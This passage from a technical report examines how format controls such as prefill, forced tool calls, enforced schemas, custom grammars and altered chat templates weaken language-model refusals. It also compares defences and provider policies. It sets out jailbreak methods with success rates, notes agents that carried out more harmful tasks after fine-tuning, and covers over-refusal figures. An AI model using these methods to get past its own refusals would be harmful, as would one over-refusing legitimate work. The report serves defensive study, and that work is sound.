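| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | not tested | 31.5 | 5.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0 | not tested | 60.0 | 2.0 |

The probe also works well here, so it must detect more than one model's style. It is less clear how well it would work against someone trying to fool it. Zou and colleagues tried a similar probe that reads every token of the reply, and they caution that their attackers did not know about the probe.

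On Gemma-2-9B, the re-inserted marker raised a false alarm on 6.2% of XSTest prompts and the probe on 0.4%. On seven standard benchmarks, neither method's false-alarm rate exceeded 1.8%. These figures count only alarms from the checks, and the model also refuses some harmless prompts by itself. A probe check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, while a separate guard model takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token reply. Some harmful text can still reach the user before the next check.

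This approach should also work for structured output, though nobody appears to have tested it. The check runs in a temporary copy, where the software doesn't have to enforce the caller's grammar, and the software itself ends the reply. A schema therefore couldn't block the refusal the way it blocks one written by the model.

### Fixed openings that help the defender

If the first tokens of a reply have so much influence, developers can use them too. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tried this after finding that training on harmless web and coding tasks made agents less safe. The training raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on ordinary web tasks from 2.4% to 22.4%, but also raised the share of harmful web tasks the agent carried out from 32.9% to 64.4%.

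The researchers first made every reply begin with "I can't". The web agent then refused all the harmful tasks, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. They needed an opening that would lead to a refusal only when the task was harmful.

Their method, Prefix Injection Guard, searches for one automatically. GPT-4o suggests five openings in each of 20 rounds, and the software tries each opening p on a small set of tasks:

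score(p) = share of harmful tasks refused + share of harmless tasks not refused

An opening scores 1 if it makes the agent refuse every task or never makes it refuse. Only an opening that helps the agent distinguish between the two kinds of task can score higher. Once a good enough opening is found, GPT-4o receives the best ones so far as examples for the next round, and the opening with the highest score is chosen. One such opening for a web agent is a comment, placed before the action, that commits the agent to helping with constructive tasks and declining harmful ones.

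Across the open-weight models, the method raised the refusal rate on harmful tasks by an average of 66.2 percentage points for web agents and 44.6 for coding agents. Success on harmless tasks fell by 1.8 points for both types of agent. The coding agent built on Llama-3.1-8B still refused only 35.6% of harmful tasks, so the method is best used alongside other safeguards.

The Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks when the researchers' text opened its reply, but only 14.3% when they instead searched for text to put at the end of the user's prompt. They had to use the prompt for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose providers did not let them write the opening. Adding text to the prompt worked much better on these models than on Llama, and raised Gemini's refusal rate by 66 points. Still, the Llama result suggests that withdrawing prefill can deprive honest developers of a useful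 safety measure.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, train the model to write a safe opening itself. Before each reply, the model writes a line about what the user is trying to achieve and then a line that commits it to comply or refuse. The training uses reinforcement learning on conversations that the researchers built from requests already known to be harmful or harmless. A simple rule can therefore set the reward, which depends only on the last turn:

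R = 1 if the decision matches the known label and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise

Without the condition on empty replies, a model could earn full reward on harmful conversations by writing only "refuse". In a second version, another model judges the reply, and the model being trained can also choose to redirect the user safely.

The training is meant to stop attackers who spread a harmful request over several messages. On five sets of such conversations, the rule-based version raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. It also increased false refusals. On XSTest, they rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. On XSB, another test of false refusals, they rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest. That seems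 generous when both models wrongly refuse more than half the prompts in XSB, even if those prompts are deliberately difficult.

A caller who can prefill the reply remains a problem. When the researchers prefilled the decision line with "refuse", even the untrained models gave only safe replies. But when they also prefilled the start of a harmful answer after that line, a few tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model resisted longer prefills, but the trained Qwen model was hardly better against them than the untrained one. Ma and colleagues designed the defence for attackers who control only the user's messages, so this doesn't contradict their main result.

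### From chat to tool calls

Only circuit breakers and Prefix Injection Guard have results on agents' actions. The tests of recovery examples, Any-Depth Alignment and ShallowDefend described above used only chat.

Zou and colleagues also tested forced calls. They added function-calling examples to both training sets and gave Llama-3-8B 100 harmful requests with matching tool definitions. When the reply had to begin with a function's name, circuit breakers cut the rate of harmful compliance by more than 80%. The model did about as well as before on a benchmark of ordinary function calls. The result is encouraging, but it covers one small model from 2024, and the training included data made for this purpose. Hahm and colleagues tested agents that wrote their actions as text or code, without a forced call. An API that starts the reply inside the call would leave no room for their opening or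 for ShallowDefend's decision line.

Results from chat may not carry over to tool calls. A probe trained only on chat replies could lose accuracy when the prompt contains tool schemas, as the chat-based refusal direction did in tests by Pan and colleagues.

A short tool call like the weather lookup would also end before a check scheduled every 100 tokens, and the caller's software might already have run it by then. *Any-Depth Alignment* proposes, as future work, inserting the marker just before an agent acts, which would let the software check even a forced call in time to block it.

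## Which features have hosted providers restricted, and which should they?

OpenAI does not offer prefill, and Anthropic has rejected it on every new model since February 2026. Since September, Anthropic has also rejected forced tool calls on all its new models except Claude Haiku 5.5. Both companies still enforce schemas that callers write. The evidence for ending prefill is fairly good, but the evidence for ending forced tool calls is weaker. The evidence favours keeping enforced schemas as long as the model can refuse within them.

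### Anthropic's changes, model by model

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) give dates for most of the steps. Structured outputs entered public beta on 14 November 2025 and left it on 29 January 2026. On 5 February, the company released Claude Opus 4.6, which does not accept prefill. Opus 4.7 followed in April and also rejects changes to the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities.

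Anthropic ended forced calls on 1 September, starting with Claude Fable 5.1 and its restricted-access counterpart, Mythos 5.1. It extended the rule to Opus 5.5 on 22 September and to Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September. The API rejects forced calls to these models with a 400 error, the HTTP code for an invalid request.

| Model | Released | Prefill | Forced tool call | Changed sampling settings | Reasoning before the answer |
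|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | accepted | accepted | accepted | optional |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | rejected | accepted | accepted | optional |
| Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | rejected | accepted | rejected | optional |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | rejected | accepted | rejected | always on |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | rejected | accepted | rejected | on by default |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | rejected | rejected | rejected | always on |
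| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | rejected | rejected | rejected | always on |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | rejected | rejected | rejected | partly optional |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | rejected | accepted | rejected | on by default |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | rejected | rejected | rejected | always on |

These rules apply to individual models, so a caller who wants prefill can still use Haiku 4.5. The option disappears only as Anthropic retires its older models. The company had scheduled Sonnet 4.5, which also accepts prefill, for retirement on 30 November.

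### Do the stated reasons fit?

Anthropic's reason for ending prefill, according to its *Prompting best practices*, is that newer models are capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses no longer need it. The passage does not mention attacks, but it lists avoiding "unnecessary refusals" as a common use and adds that Claude is now much better at refusing only when it should. So some honest developers were using prefill for the same purpose as attackers, to keep the model from refusing.

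Anthropic may also have restricted prefill partly because it conflicts with reasoning. According to *Prefill (Anthropic)*, a glossary entry from PromptLayer, which makes prompt-management tools, Anthropic's documentation described prefill as incompatible with extended thinking. A model can't reason before its answer if the caller has already begun the answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 rejects prefill even when the caller leaves reasoning off.

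For forced tool calls, Anthropic does cite the model's reasoning. Its *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* explains that the model always thinks first and that a forced call would skip this step. The model would then reason inside the tool's arguments, which lowers their quality.

Most of the table fits this account, but Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 don't fit neatly. Fable 5 accepts forced calls even though it always reasons. Sonnet 5.5 rejects them even though a caller can turn off the reasoning that comes before a reply. Always-on reasoning is a good reason to end forced calls, but it didn't oblige Anthropic to do so.

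Ending forced calls could still make the models safer, whatever the purpose of the change. In AgentHarm, GPT-4o refused more harmful tasks when the researchers told it to reason about its planned calls before making them, and a forced call removes that step. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much the change has affected refusals on Fable 5.1 or later models.

The release notes give no reason for rejecting changed sampling settings. Such changes can interfere with the statistical watermark that Anthropic adds to text, but it is unclear whether the restriction and the watermark are connected. Opus 4.7 was already rejecting such changes in April, and the notes first mention a watermark in September, with Fable 5.1.

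### OpenAI, Google and the resellers

OpenAI has been more direct about safety. In a post in the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, the company says it would like to allow prefill but has no plans to, because prefill "gets around some of our policy/safety training".

Ted Sanders, an OpenAI employee, has also asked Anthropic to follow suit by disabling prefill. In *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, a page of posts on the Alignment Forum, he argued that all the large providers could plausibly agree to disable it. He added that the longer some of them kept it, the more likely the rest would be to give up and serve their models less safely. A reply, apparently from someone at Anthropic, said that one reason the company kept prefill at the time was that it believed its Constitutional Classifiers, separate systems that screen for harmful content,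 were robust to it.

OpenAI has kept its other format controls: forced calls, enforced schemas and caller-written grammars. Google's models have accepted forced calls, which Wu and colleagues used against Gemini 1.5 Pro, and enforced schemas, which Zhang and colleagues used against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all offered some form of prefill through their own APIs in 2025, though they may have changed this since. Li and colleagues used prefill that year to attack DeepSeek V3. The four companies also publish the weights of many of their models, and anyone who runs those models themselves could still use prefill even if the API blocked it.

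The same model can be available through several cloud resellers' APIs, and Anthropic's rule on prefill seems to apply to all of them. One developer's working code on Amazon Bedrock failed with a 400 error after a switch from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, according to *Bedrock (Claude 4.6) 環境における pre-fill 廃止と代替手段の整理* (2026), a Japanese post on the change. Structured outputs, the replacement for prefill, reached resellers more slowly. They were still in beta on Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry when they left beta on Anthropic's own API.

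### Trend Micro's prefill tests

A reseller's settings can determine whether an attack reaches the model. In 2026, the security company Trend Micro published tests by Kien Do, who sent 420 attack attempts to each model through whichever service hosted it. The attempts used 14 kinds of opening and aimed either to obtain malicious code or to make the model reveal its system prompt.

| Model | Service | Successes in 420 attempts | Success rate |
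|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | 66 | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google Vertex AI | 35 | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | self-hosted | 14 | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | self-hosted | 13 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | 6 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | self-hosted | 3 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Microsoft Azure | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Vertex AI | 0 | request rejected |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | request rejected |
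| Llama-3.1-8B | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | request rejected |

The three zeros are a result of the API, since the models never received the text. Do's list of services that block prefill includes Bedrock, but that is too broad. Bedrock rejected prefill for these two open-weight models, but the Japanese developer's prefilled requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 had worked there.

The other rates are lower than those in earlier studies, partly because they average over all 14 kinds of opening. If one opening worked on every prompt and the other 13 never did, the rate would be 7.1%, even though an attacker could use the one that always worked. Most of the successes came from openings placed after an invented conversation in which the model had already agreed to cooperate. Because Do reports no run without prefill, the tests can't show how much of the effect came from the prefill.

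The low figure for Claude Sonnet 4 also depends on which openings were used. Most of Do's openings were short and generic, whereas *Any-Depth Alignment* found that the same model seldom refused after long harmful prefills.

Some of the report's counts are also inconsistent. The text gives 11 models, but the table has ten. Thirty prompts for each of two goals, with 14 openings, would make 840 attempts per model instead of 420. The results for the two OpenAI models may also not involve true prefill. In the GPT-4o example that Do prints, the model starts a new JSON object instead of continuing the one supplied, so Azure may have treated the supplied text as a finished message and opened a new turn after it.

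Do recommends that every API reject requests whose last message has the assistant's role, and expects no effect on normal use. The recommendation is sensible, but Anthropic's customers found that rejecting these requests does affect normal use.

### What removal broke

Anthropic's change broke some programs whose developers had used prefill deliberately. ProAndMax complained in *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* that there had been no deprecation period and that prefills scattered across a codebase would be slow to fix. The change also broke programs whose developers hadn't meant to use prefill. Agno found that some agent conversations happened to end with an assistant message, which led to silent failures or malformed requests. Its software now adds a user message to the end of such conversations.

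Most legitimate uses have a substitute. Anthropic recommends using structured outputs to get a fixed format and a system prompt instruction to skip preambles. To resume an interrupted reply, a caller can quote its last words in a user message and ask the model to continue from there.

ProAndMax automated one such substitute with a wrapper around Anthropic's software library that turns a prefill into a system instruction to begin the reply with those words. This doesn't bring back the weakness, because the model can still begin its reply differently. In tests by Li and colleagues, asking for an agreeable opening in the prompt had almost no effect.

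Enforced schemas are a less certain replacement for prefill, because a schema can also contain fixed text. Zhang and colleagues used such text to attack GPT-4o and Gemini, but there appear to be no published results on whether the attack works on current Claude models. Anthropic's move from prefill to schemas may have replaced one route of attack with a similar one.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, organisations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use structured outputs on those two models. They also cannot use strict tool use, which makes a call's arguments fit the tool's schema. These customers have therefore lost prefill, forced calls and enforced schemas, so they have to ask for the format in the prompt and check the result in their own code.

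Some uses of prefill have no full substitute. Hahm and colleagues found that starting an agent's reply with a safe opening made it refuse harmful tasks far more often than adding text to the prompt did. Developers can't do this through an API that doesn't support prefill.

### What a caller can still invent

Removing prefill does not stop a caller from inventing earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic still accepts assistant messages anywhere except at the end, and the attack by Liu and colleagues relied on inventing earlier tool calls and error messages.

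Two newer features come close to a defence, although Anthropic doesn't present either as one. Starting with Fable 5.1, when a caller sends back a block of the model's reasoning, the API checks whether the caller has changed anything that came before it. Anthropic enforces this check for every account on Fable 5.2. The check protects the model's existing reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the model wrote every assistant message in the history.

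Message threads, in beta since 2 November, could do more. Anthropic's servers keep the conversation and the caller sends only new messages, which is meant to make long conversations faster. If a provider made such threads compulsory and accepted no assistant messages from callers, it would have a trustworthy record of the conversation. The attack by Liu and colleagues depends on the provider not having one. These restrictions would also prevent developers from editing old conversations or moving them in from another company's model.

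### How a program recognises a refusal

Any provider that keeps format controls needs a way to report a refusal that doesn't fit the format. OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field, which the developer's program should check before reading the answer.

According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a declined request to Claude's API returns HTTP status 200, the code for success. The response also includes an object that names the policy area and a stop reason, the label for why the reply ended, set to "refusal". A program that checks only for error codes would miss the refusal.

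Suppose a company's program uses Claude to extract line items from invoices, and a harmless order for laboratory supplies triggers Claude's biology classifier. The program receives HTTP status 200 and perhaps an incomplete JSON object. It should check the stop reason first, discard any partial output and pass the invoice to a person. If it parses the partial output instead, it might record an order with missing items.

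The caller can also have the API send a declined request to another model. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic allows Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as replacements. The API doesn't retry requests that a classifier has blocked as attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

Refusals can delay callers and also cost them money. In September, Anthropic resumed charging for some refusals that arrive before any output, but only in three categories where it measures few false positives, including biology. Cybersecurity is not one of the three, which suggests that Anthropic's classifiers still block a fair number of legitimate cybersecurity requests.

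### The features compared

The judgements in the table combine the results from earlier sections with the substitutes and costs above.

| Feature | What the caller fixes | Honest uses | Evidence that it weakens refusal | Safer substitute | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | The first words of the reply | Skipping preambles, resuming a reply, setting a safe opening | Strong, on many models up to 2025 | An instruction or an enforced schema | Broken code and less outside testing |
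| Forced tool call | That the reply begins with a call | Programs that can't use prose | Moderate, mostly on models from 2024 | Automatic choice with an instruction | Occasional prose instead of a call |
| Enforced schema | The layout and any fixed text | Extracting data, filling in forms | Strong for fixed harmful text, mixed for ordinary schemas | A schema with a refusal option | Malformed output in many products |
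| Caller's own grammar | Which text is valid at all | Code and query languages | Fairly strong, but from one study | Checking the output afterwards | No guarantee for unusual formats |
| Sampling settings | How readily unlikely tokens appear | More varied or more repeatable replies | Weak | The default settings | Small for most callers |

A short calculation shows why sampling settings matter less than prefill. The best known of them, the temperature T, changes each token's probability to

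p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The chatbot that must not reveal the ending of a detective novel started a refusal with probability 0.98 and opened agreeably with probability 0.02. Suppose each opening is a single token. At a temperature of 2, the odds against an agreeable opening fall from 49:1 to 7:1, a probability of 0.125. At the default temperature of 1, seven attempts give almost the same chance of at least one agreeable opening (1 − 0.98⁷ = 0.13). Raising the temperature therefore saves the attacker about six attempts, whereas prefill makes the agreeable opening certain. A high temperature also makes the rest of the reply less coherent.

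### Removing a feature

Prefill is the best candidate for removal. Prefill attacks take little effort and have worked on models from many developers, and an instruction can replace most honest uses while leaving the model able to decline. The API can block prefill by checking the role of the last message, which needs no classifier and can't be bypassed by clever wording.

Removing prefill makes sense as long as the provider doesn't treat the removal as a substitute for better training or filters. Opponents can argue that it achieves little because attackers have other methods. Li and colleagues' results on Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly support this objection, because an existing prompt attack worked far better than prefill did. But adding prefill made that attack even more successful.

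The case for removing forced calls is weaker. In AgentHarm, forcing a call usually had less effect than a jailbreak template, and the larger effects that Wu and colleagues measured also relied on a hostile tool definition. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier. A provider could reasonably end forced calls on models that always reason, to preserve their reasoning, and keep them on other models until someone repeats the comparison on a current model.

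Removing enforced schemas would be a mistake on present evidence. Anthropic recommends them in place of both prefill and forced calls. A provider that also withdrew enforced schemas would leave developers with only instructions to control output format, and many would probably move to a provider with fewer restrictions.

### Keeping a guaranteed refusal path

For forced calls and schemas, a better option is to keep the feature but always let the model refuse. Zhang and colleagues proposed a refusal token that no grammar can block. The same idea would work for a forced call. The model would reason first, and the decoding software would then allow only the start of a tool call or the refusal token. Developers would always receive either a valid call or a clear refusal.

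Anthropic's substitute achieves part of this with existing features. Anthropic advises callers to leave the tool choice on automatic, name the tool in an instruction and turn on strict tool use. If the application needs the tool call on that turn, the caller can add a system message after the user's latest message, saying that the call is required and telling Claude to begin its response with it. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as reliable at following such instructions, but gives no figure. The model can still respond without calling the tool, so the program must be able to handle prose.

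A refusal path requires training as well as software, because a model that never outputs the refusal token would be no safer than one without it. Llama-3.1-8B rarely chose the refusal option that Chen and colleagues added to their multiple-choice questions. A provider should therefore publish how often its models refuse harmful requests with each format control turned on.

### Keeping the feature and filtering the output

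Filters leave legitimate software intact and can catch attacks that use no format control at all. But because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the others. In a million requests, it stops 95 harmful ones and misses 5, but it also blocks about 5,000 harmless ones.

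Real classifiers have the same problem. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable's cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline requests. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable than its predecessor.

A provider can wrongly block fewer requests by running its strictest filter only on those that use a risky feature. If 2% of requests contained a custom grammar or long fixed text in a schema, the same filter would wrongly block about 100 of every million requests the provider receives, instead of 5,000. It would also catch fewer harmful requests, so the provider would still need an ordinary filter for the rest. For grammars, this seems better than removing the feature, because the harmful request in the attack by Zhang, Lu and Li appears openly in the user's message, where a filter can read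 it. For schemas, the filter must also read the fixed text.

### Limiting a feature to verified callers

A provider can also give different callers different controls over the same model, as Anthropic already does with its content safeguards. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and is open only to vetted people and organisations.

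So far the company has not extended verified access to output format. Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 reject prefill and forced calls just as Fable does, so even a vetted laboratory can't use them. Verified access would be most useful here, because outside researchers need these controls to test whether a model's refusals hold up after a harmful opening. Without them, an API user can measure how often a model starts a refusal but learns little about what happens when it doesn't.

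The retirement of older models makes the loss worse. Researchers can apply for continued access to Claude 3 Opus, one of the three Claude models in the AgentHarm comparison, but Anthropic's retirement notices for the other two, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mention no such access. Researchers can also apply to use Claude Sonnet 4, the hosted model on which *Any-Depth Alignment* measured refusal after long prefills. This access lets them check some old results but doesn't help them test current models.

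Verifying customers takes staff time and favours established institutions over independent researchers, and an attacker who steals a key gains its owner's privileges. A verified account may also belong to a reseller that passes on requests from thousands of people the provider doesn't know. In October, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let resellers tell Anthropic which end customer sent each request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer without cutting off the reseller. A reseller could also use these records to offer prefill or custom grammars only to a few vetted customers.

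## What can be restricted when the weights are public?

Nobody can stop a person who runs open weights on their own machine from using prefill, forcing a tool call, enforcing a grammar or changing the weights. Restrictions can still protect others, such as the users of an agent that a business has built on the model. They can also limit attackers who lack the hardware to run a large model and must use a host. The developer before release, the host, the maintainers of serving software and the business that deploys the agent can still choose what to restrict.

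### What a download leaves out

A model's weights supply only next-token probabilities, and serving software handles everything else. Anthropic enforces its restrictions on prefill and forced calls in software on its own servers, and downloaded weights include no such restrictions.

Suppose the publisher releases the weights of the chatbot that must not give away the ending of a detective novel. The publisher can reject prefill on its own website, but a reader who downloads the weights can still prefill the chatbot's responses.

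Refusal training still has an effect when the weights are public, because it changes the weights. If the publisher had trained the chatbot to refuse in 90% of cases after an agreeable opening, each attempt would succeed with probability 0.10. But the reader can make as many attempts as they like. If 20 different openings gave independent results, at least one would work with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. The reader could also fine-tune the chatbot until it stopped refusing.

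### Fifty open-weight models under prefill

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, of the research group FAR.AI, ran the largest test of this weakness in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, published in February 2026. They tested 50 models from six developers, including versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3 and 4, GPT-OSS, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7. They used 179 prompts from ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

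The researchers used 23 kinds of opening with five versions of each, which gave 115 attempts per request. A language model without working refusals wrote most of the openings, so an attacker would not need to compose them. Two judge models then scored each reply without seeing the prefill. One gave a helpfulness score h₁, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the other gave a score h₂ of either 0 or 1. A request counted as a success if at least one of its 115 replies satisfied

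min(h₁, h₂) ≥ 0.8

For comparison, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. This control was necessary because DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

The most effective single kind of opening succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and GPT-OSS 120B. With all 23 kinds, the success rate approached 100% on nearly every model. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, with success rates of about 32% for the most effective kind and 75% for all 23.

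Success depended heavily on the wording of the opening. Averaged over six recent models, the most effective kind of opening succeeded on 73.7% of requests, compared with 47.1% for openings that agreed and named the topic and 19.6% for generic agreement. Tests that use one generic opening can therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking series they were more vulnerable.

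Reasoning helped some models, but not reliably. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning, most of the reasoning models wrote the harmful content there, and often then refused in the answer. They counted these replies as successful attacks. That makes sense for someone who runs the weights and can read everything the model writes, but on a host that hides the reasoning, the caller would see only the refusal.

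GPT-OSS 120B resisted prefilled reasoning much better, but prefills that skipped its reasoning still worked. Skipping the reasoning also made the model perform worse, with most of these prefills lowering its score on a mathematics benchmark, normally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 percentage points. A prefill tailored to this model succeeded 92.2% of the time and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points. The researchers did little prompt engineering to produce it.

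These results rely on automated judges, and nobody checked whether the harmful instructions were correct. The requests were also fairly general, so an attacker with a difficult technical question might get less useful answers. The researchers urge developers to build defences against prefill into the models themselves, since a local user can switch off any external filter, but they did not test such defences.

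### Optimised openings and altered templates

Someone with the weights can also compute gradients, which show how a change to the input would affect the probability of a chosen reply. Earlier attacks used gradients to find text for the user's message, whereas *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) used them to find text for the start of the model's reply. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single optimised text worked on 71 of 100 harmful requests, 64 percentage points more than the paper's basic gradient attack on the user's message.

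The position of the text explains less of this gain than it seems to. The two attacks also aimed at slightly different phrases of agreement. When the researchers aimed a stronger version of the user-message attack at the same phrase, it did about as well as text in the reply on Llama and Gemma. Text in the reply kept a clear lead only on Qwen3-8B.

Simple prefill worked better on two of the three models and took far less computing. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried three easy variants of one opening on each of 100 AdvBench requests and counted the attack as successful if any variant worked. It succeeded on 22% of requests with Gemma-7B, 90% with Llama-3.1-8B and 99% with Qwen3-8B. The standard opening alone reached 61% on Qwen. All the prefill experiments together took about 7 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, while optimising the strongest gradient attack took about 119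 hours.

Gemma-7B was the exception. It often agreed and then refused, and the optimised text reached 31%, although on a different set of requests. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis recommend testing defences against a range of openings, because the standard one is far from the most effective.

A person who runs the weights can also rewrite the chat template. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used software to make small changes to the template's role names, boundary markers and built-in messages. They kept versions that produced many harmful answers without making the model worse at ordinary questions. They tested 12 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, several of them from 2024 or earlier. Plain requests succeeded less than 3% of the time on 11 of the models. The best template for each model succeeded on an average of 90.5% of 520 AdvBench requests, and the best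 five together succeeded on 98.2%.

The altered templates lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test by only 1.1% on average, but a cruder change, removing the template from Llama-3-8B altogether, lowered its accuracy by about 30%.

The success rates are hard to trust because the judge, which searched replies for listed phrases, made mistakes. On 520 replies that people had labelled, it recognised 92.7% of the real successes and wrongly counted 8.0% of the failures as successes. With those error rates, an attack that always worked would score about 92.7%, yet the best template for Gemma-3-4B scored 99.0%. The judge's error rates must have been different on the selected templates, possibly because a search for high scores also favours templates that trigger its mistakes.

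### Prefill compared with altered weights

An attacker who can run the weights could remove the refusals from them instead of using prefill. Qi and colleagues did this to one model with a very short fine-tuning run. Abliteration needs no training. It edits the weights to remove the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. Many attackers need neither technique, because other people publish models that are already abliterated.

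Struppek and colleagues compared prefill with abliteration on three models. The abliterated versions received the plain requests. GPT-5.2 compared the best replies from each method for clarity, completeness and depth. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last column shows how often GPT-5.2 chose the winning method's reply.

| Model | Best kind of opening, 5 attempts | All openings, 115 attempts | Abliterated, 5 attempts | Preferred reply |
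|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92.2 | at least 99 | 98.3 | prefill, 86.9% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | over 90 | near 100 | 91.6 | abliterated, 85.8% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | about 32 | 75 | 78.2 | abliterated, 92.2% |

The researchers say abliteration roughly matched the full set of prefills, with only five attempts compared with 115 for prefill. When both had five attempts, abliteration did more than twice as well on Qwen3-Next Thinking. Prefills tailored to that model narrowed the gap, raising prefill's success rate to 54.8%, or 83.8% when the researchers also ended the model's reasoning early.

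The evidence on lost capability is incomplete. Most prefills barely affected Qwen3-Next's performance in mathematics, but those that skipped GPT-OSS's reasoning hurt its performance a lot. Struppek and colleagues say that abliterated models may also lose some general ability, but they didn't measure this.

Prefill takes the least skill because it needs only a few lines of code, and it works on the day a model comes out. Fine-tuning requires suitable examples and usually more memory than running the model. None of these studies compared the cost of fine-tuning and prefill on the same model, so they don't show how much money prefill saves.

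Prefill is mainly a convenience for someone running a small model on their own computer, but it matters more for models that few people can run. Amazon Ergo, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) describes as the leading American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, the weights take up about 550 gigabytes, far more than a consumer graphics card holds. An attacker without the hardware to run the model has to use a host, where they usually can't edit the weights but may be able to send a prefill. The host's policy on prefill therefore matters even though the weights are public.

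### Before release

Only the developer can build protection into the weights that everyone downloads. Recovery examples and circuit breakers made small open-weight models more resistant to prefill. GPT-OSS's resistance to prefilled reasoning suggests that training can also help larger models.

A developer can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. A prefill can't extract information that the model never learned, and fine-tuning can add it only if the attacker already has it. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis note that researchers have tried such filtering but nobody has yet applied it at scale. Filtering would help most with specialised knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, but it can't prevent a model from writing a threatening message, which takes only ordinary language skills.

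Developers should test under prefill before release, because they can't recall copies of the weights afterwards. The results above suggest testing many openings, allowing several attempts per request, and prefilling both the reasoning and the answer. Shen and colleagues also recommend training with varied chat templates so that refusals depend less on one exact format, though they did not test this either.

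### Hosts of open-weight models

A company that serves open weights from its own machines can impose the same restrictions as the developer of a closed model. It can reject prefill, screen schemas and filter replies. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis report that several hosting providers offer prefill, but Amazon Bedrock rejected it for the two open-weight models that Trend Micro tested there.

One host's restriction has a limited effect on attackers if another host serves the same weights without it. It still protects the first host's service from misuse, and that host can also close attackers' accounts. A ban on prefill would work better if all the main hosts of the largest models adopted it, because those models are the hardest for attackers to run themselves.

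### Defaults in serving software

Hosts and businesses often use free serving software such as vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp. Its maintainers can't restrict someone who edits the code, but they decide which options a server accepts from strangers by default.

vLLM now has a sensible default for chat templates. Earlier versions let a caller send a replacement template with a request. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-61620*, a security patch makes the server reject such templates unless the operator has turned on a setting that trusts them. Template parameters caused a separate problem. Callers could use them to block the server until version 0.11.1 fixed the fault, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-62426 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

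Prefill has become easier to request. In May 2026, reviewers approved *server, webui* (ServeurpersoCom, 2026), a change to llama.cpp that lets callers ask the model to continue an unfinished assistant message the same way they would on vLLM. The request works regardless of the operator's prefill setting, so an operator who wants to block prefill now has to do it somewhere other than that setting.

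Callers can also use other format controls. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* documents structured outputs as an extra request parameter. OpenVINO's *OpenAI API chat/completions endpoint* describes a server that accepts forced tool calls, schemas and even a format consisting of one fixed string. If that server can't process a format, it answers without enforcing the format, so a developer's program still has to check the reply.

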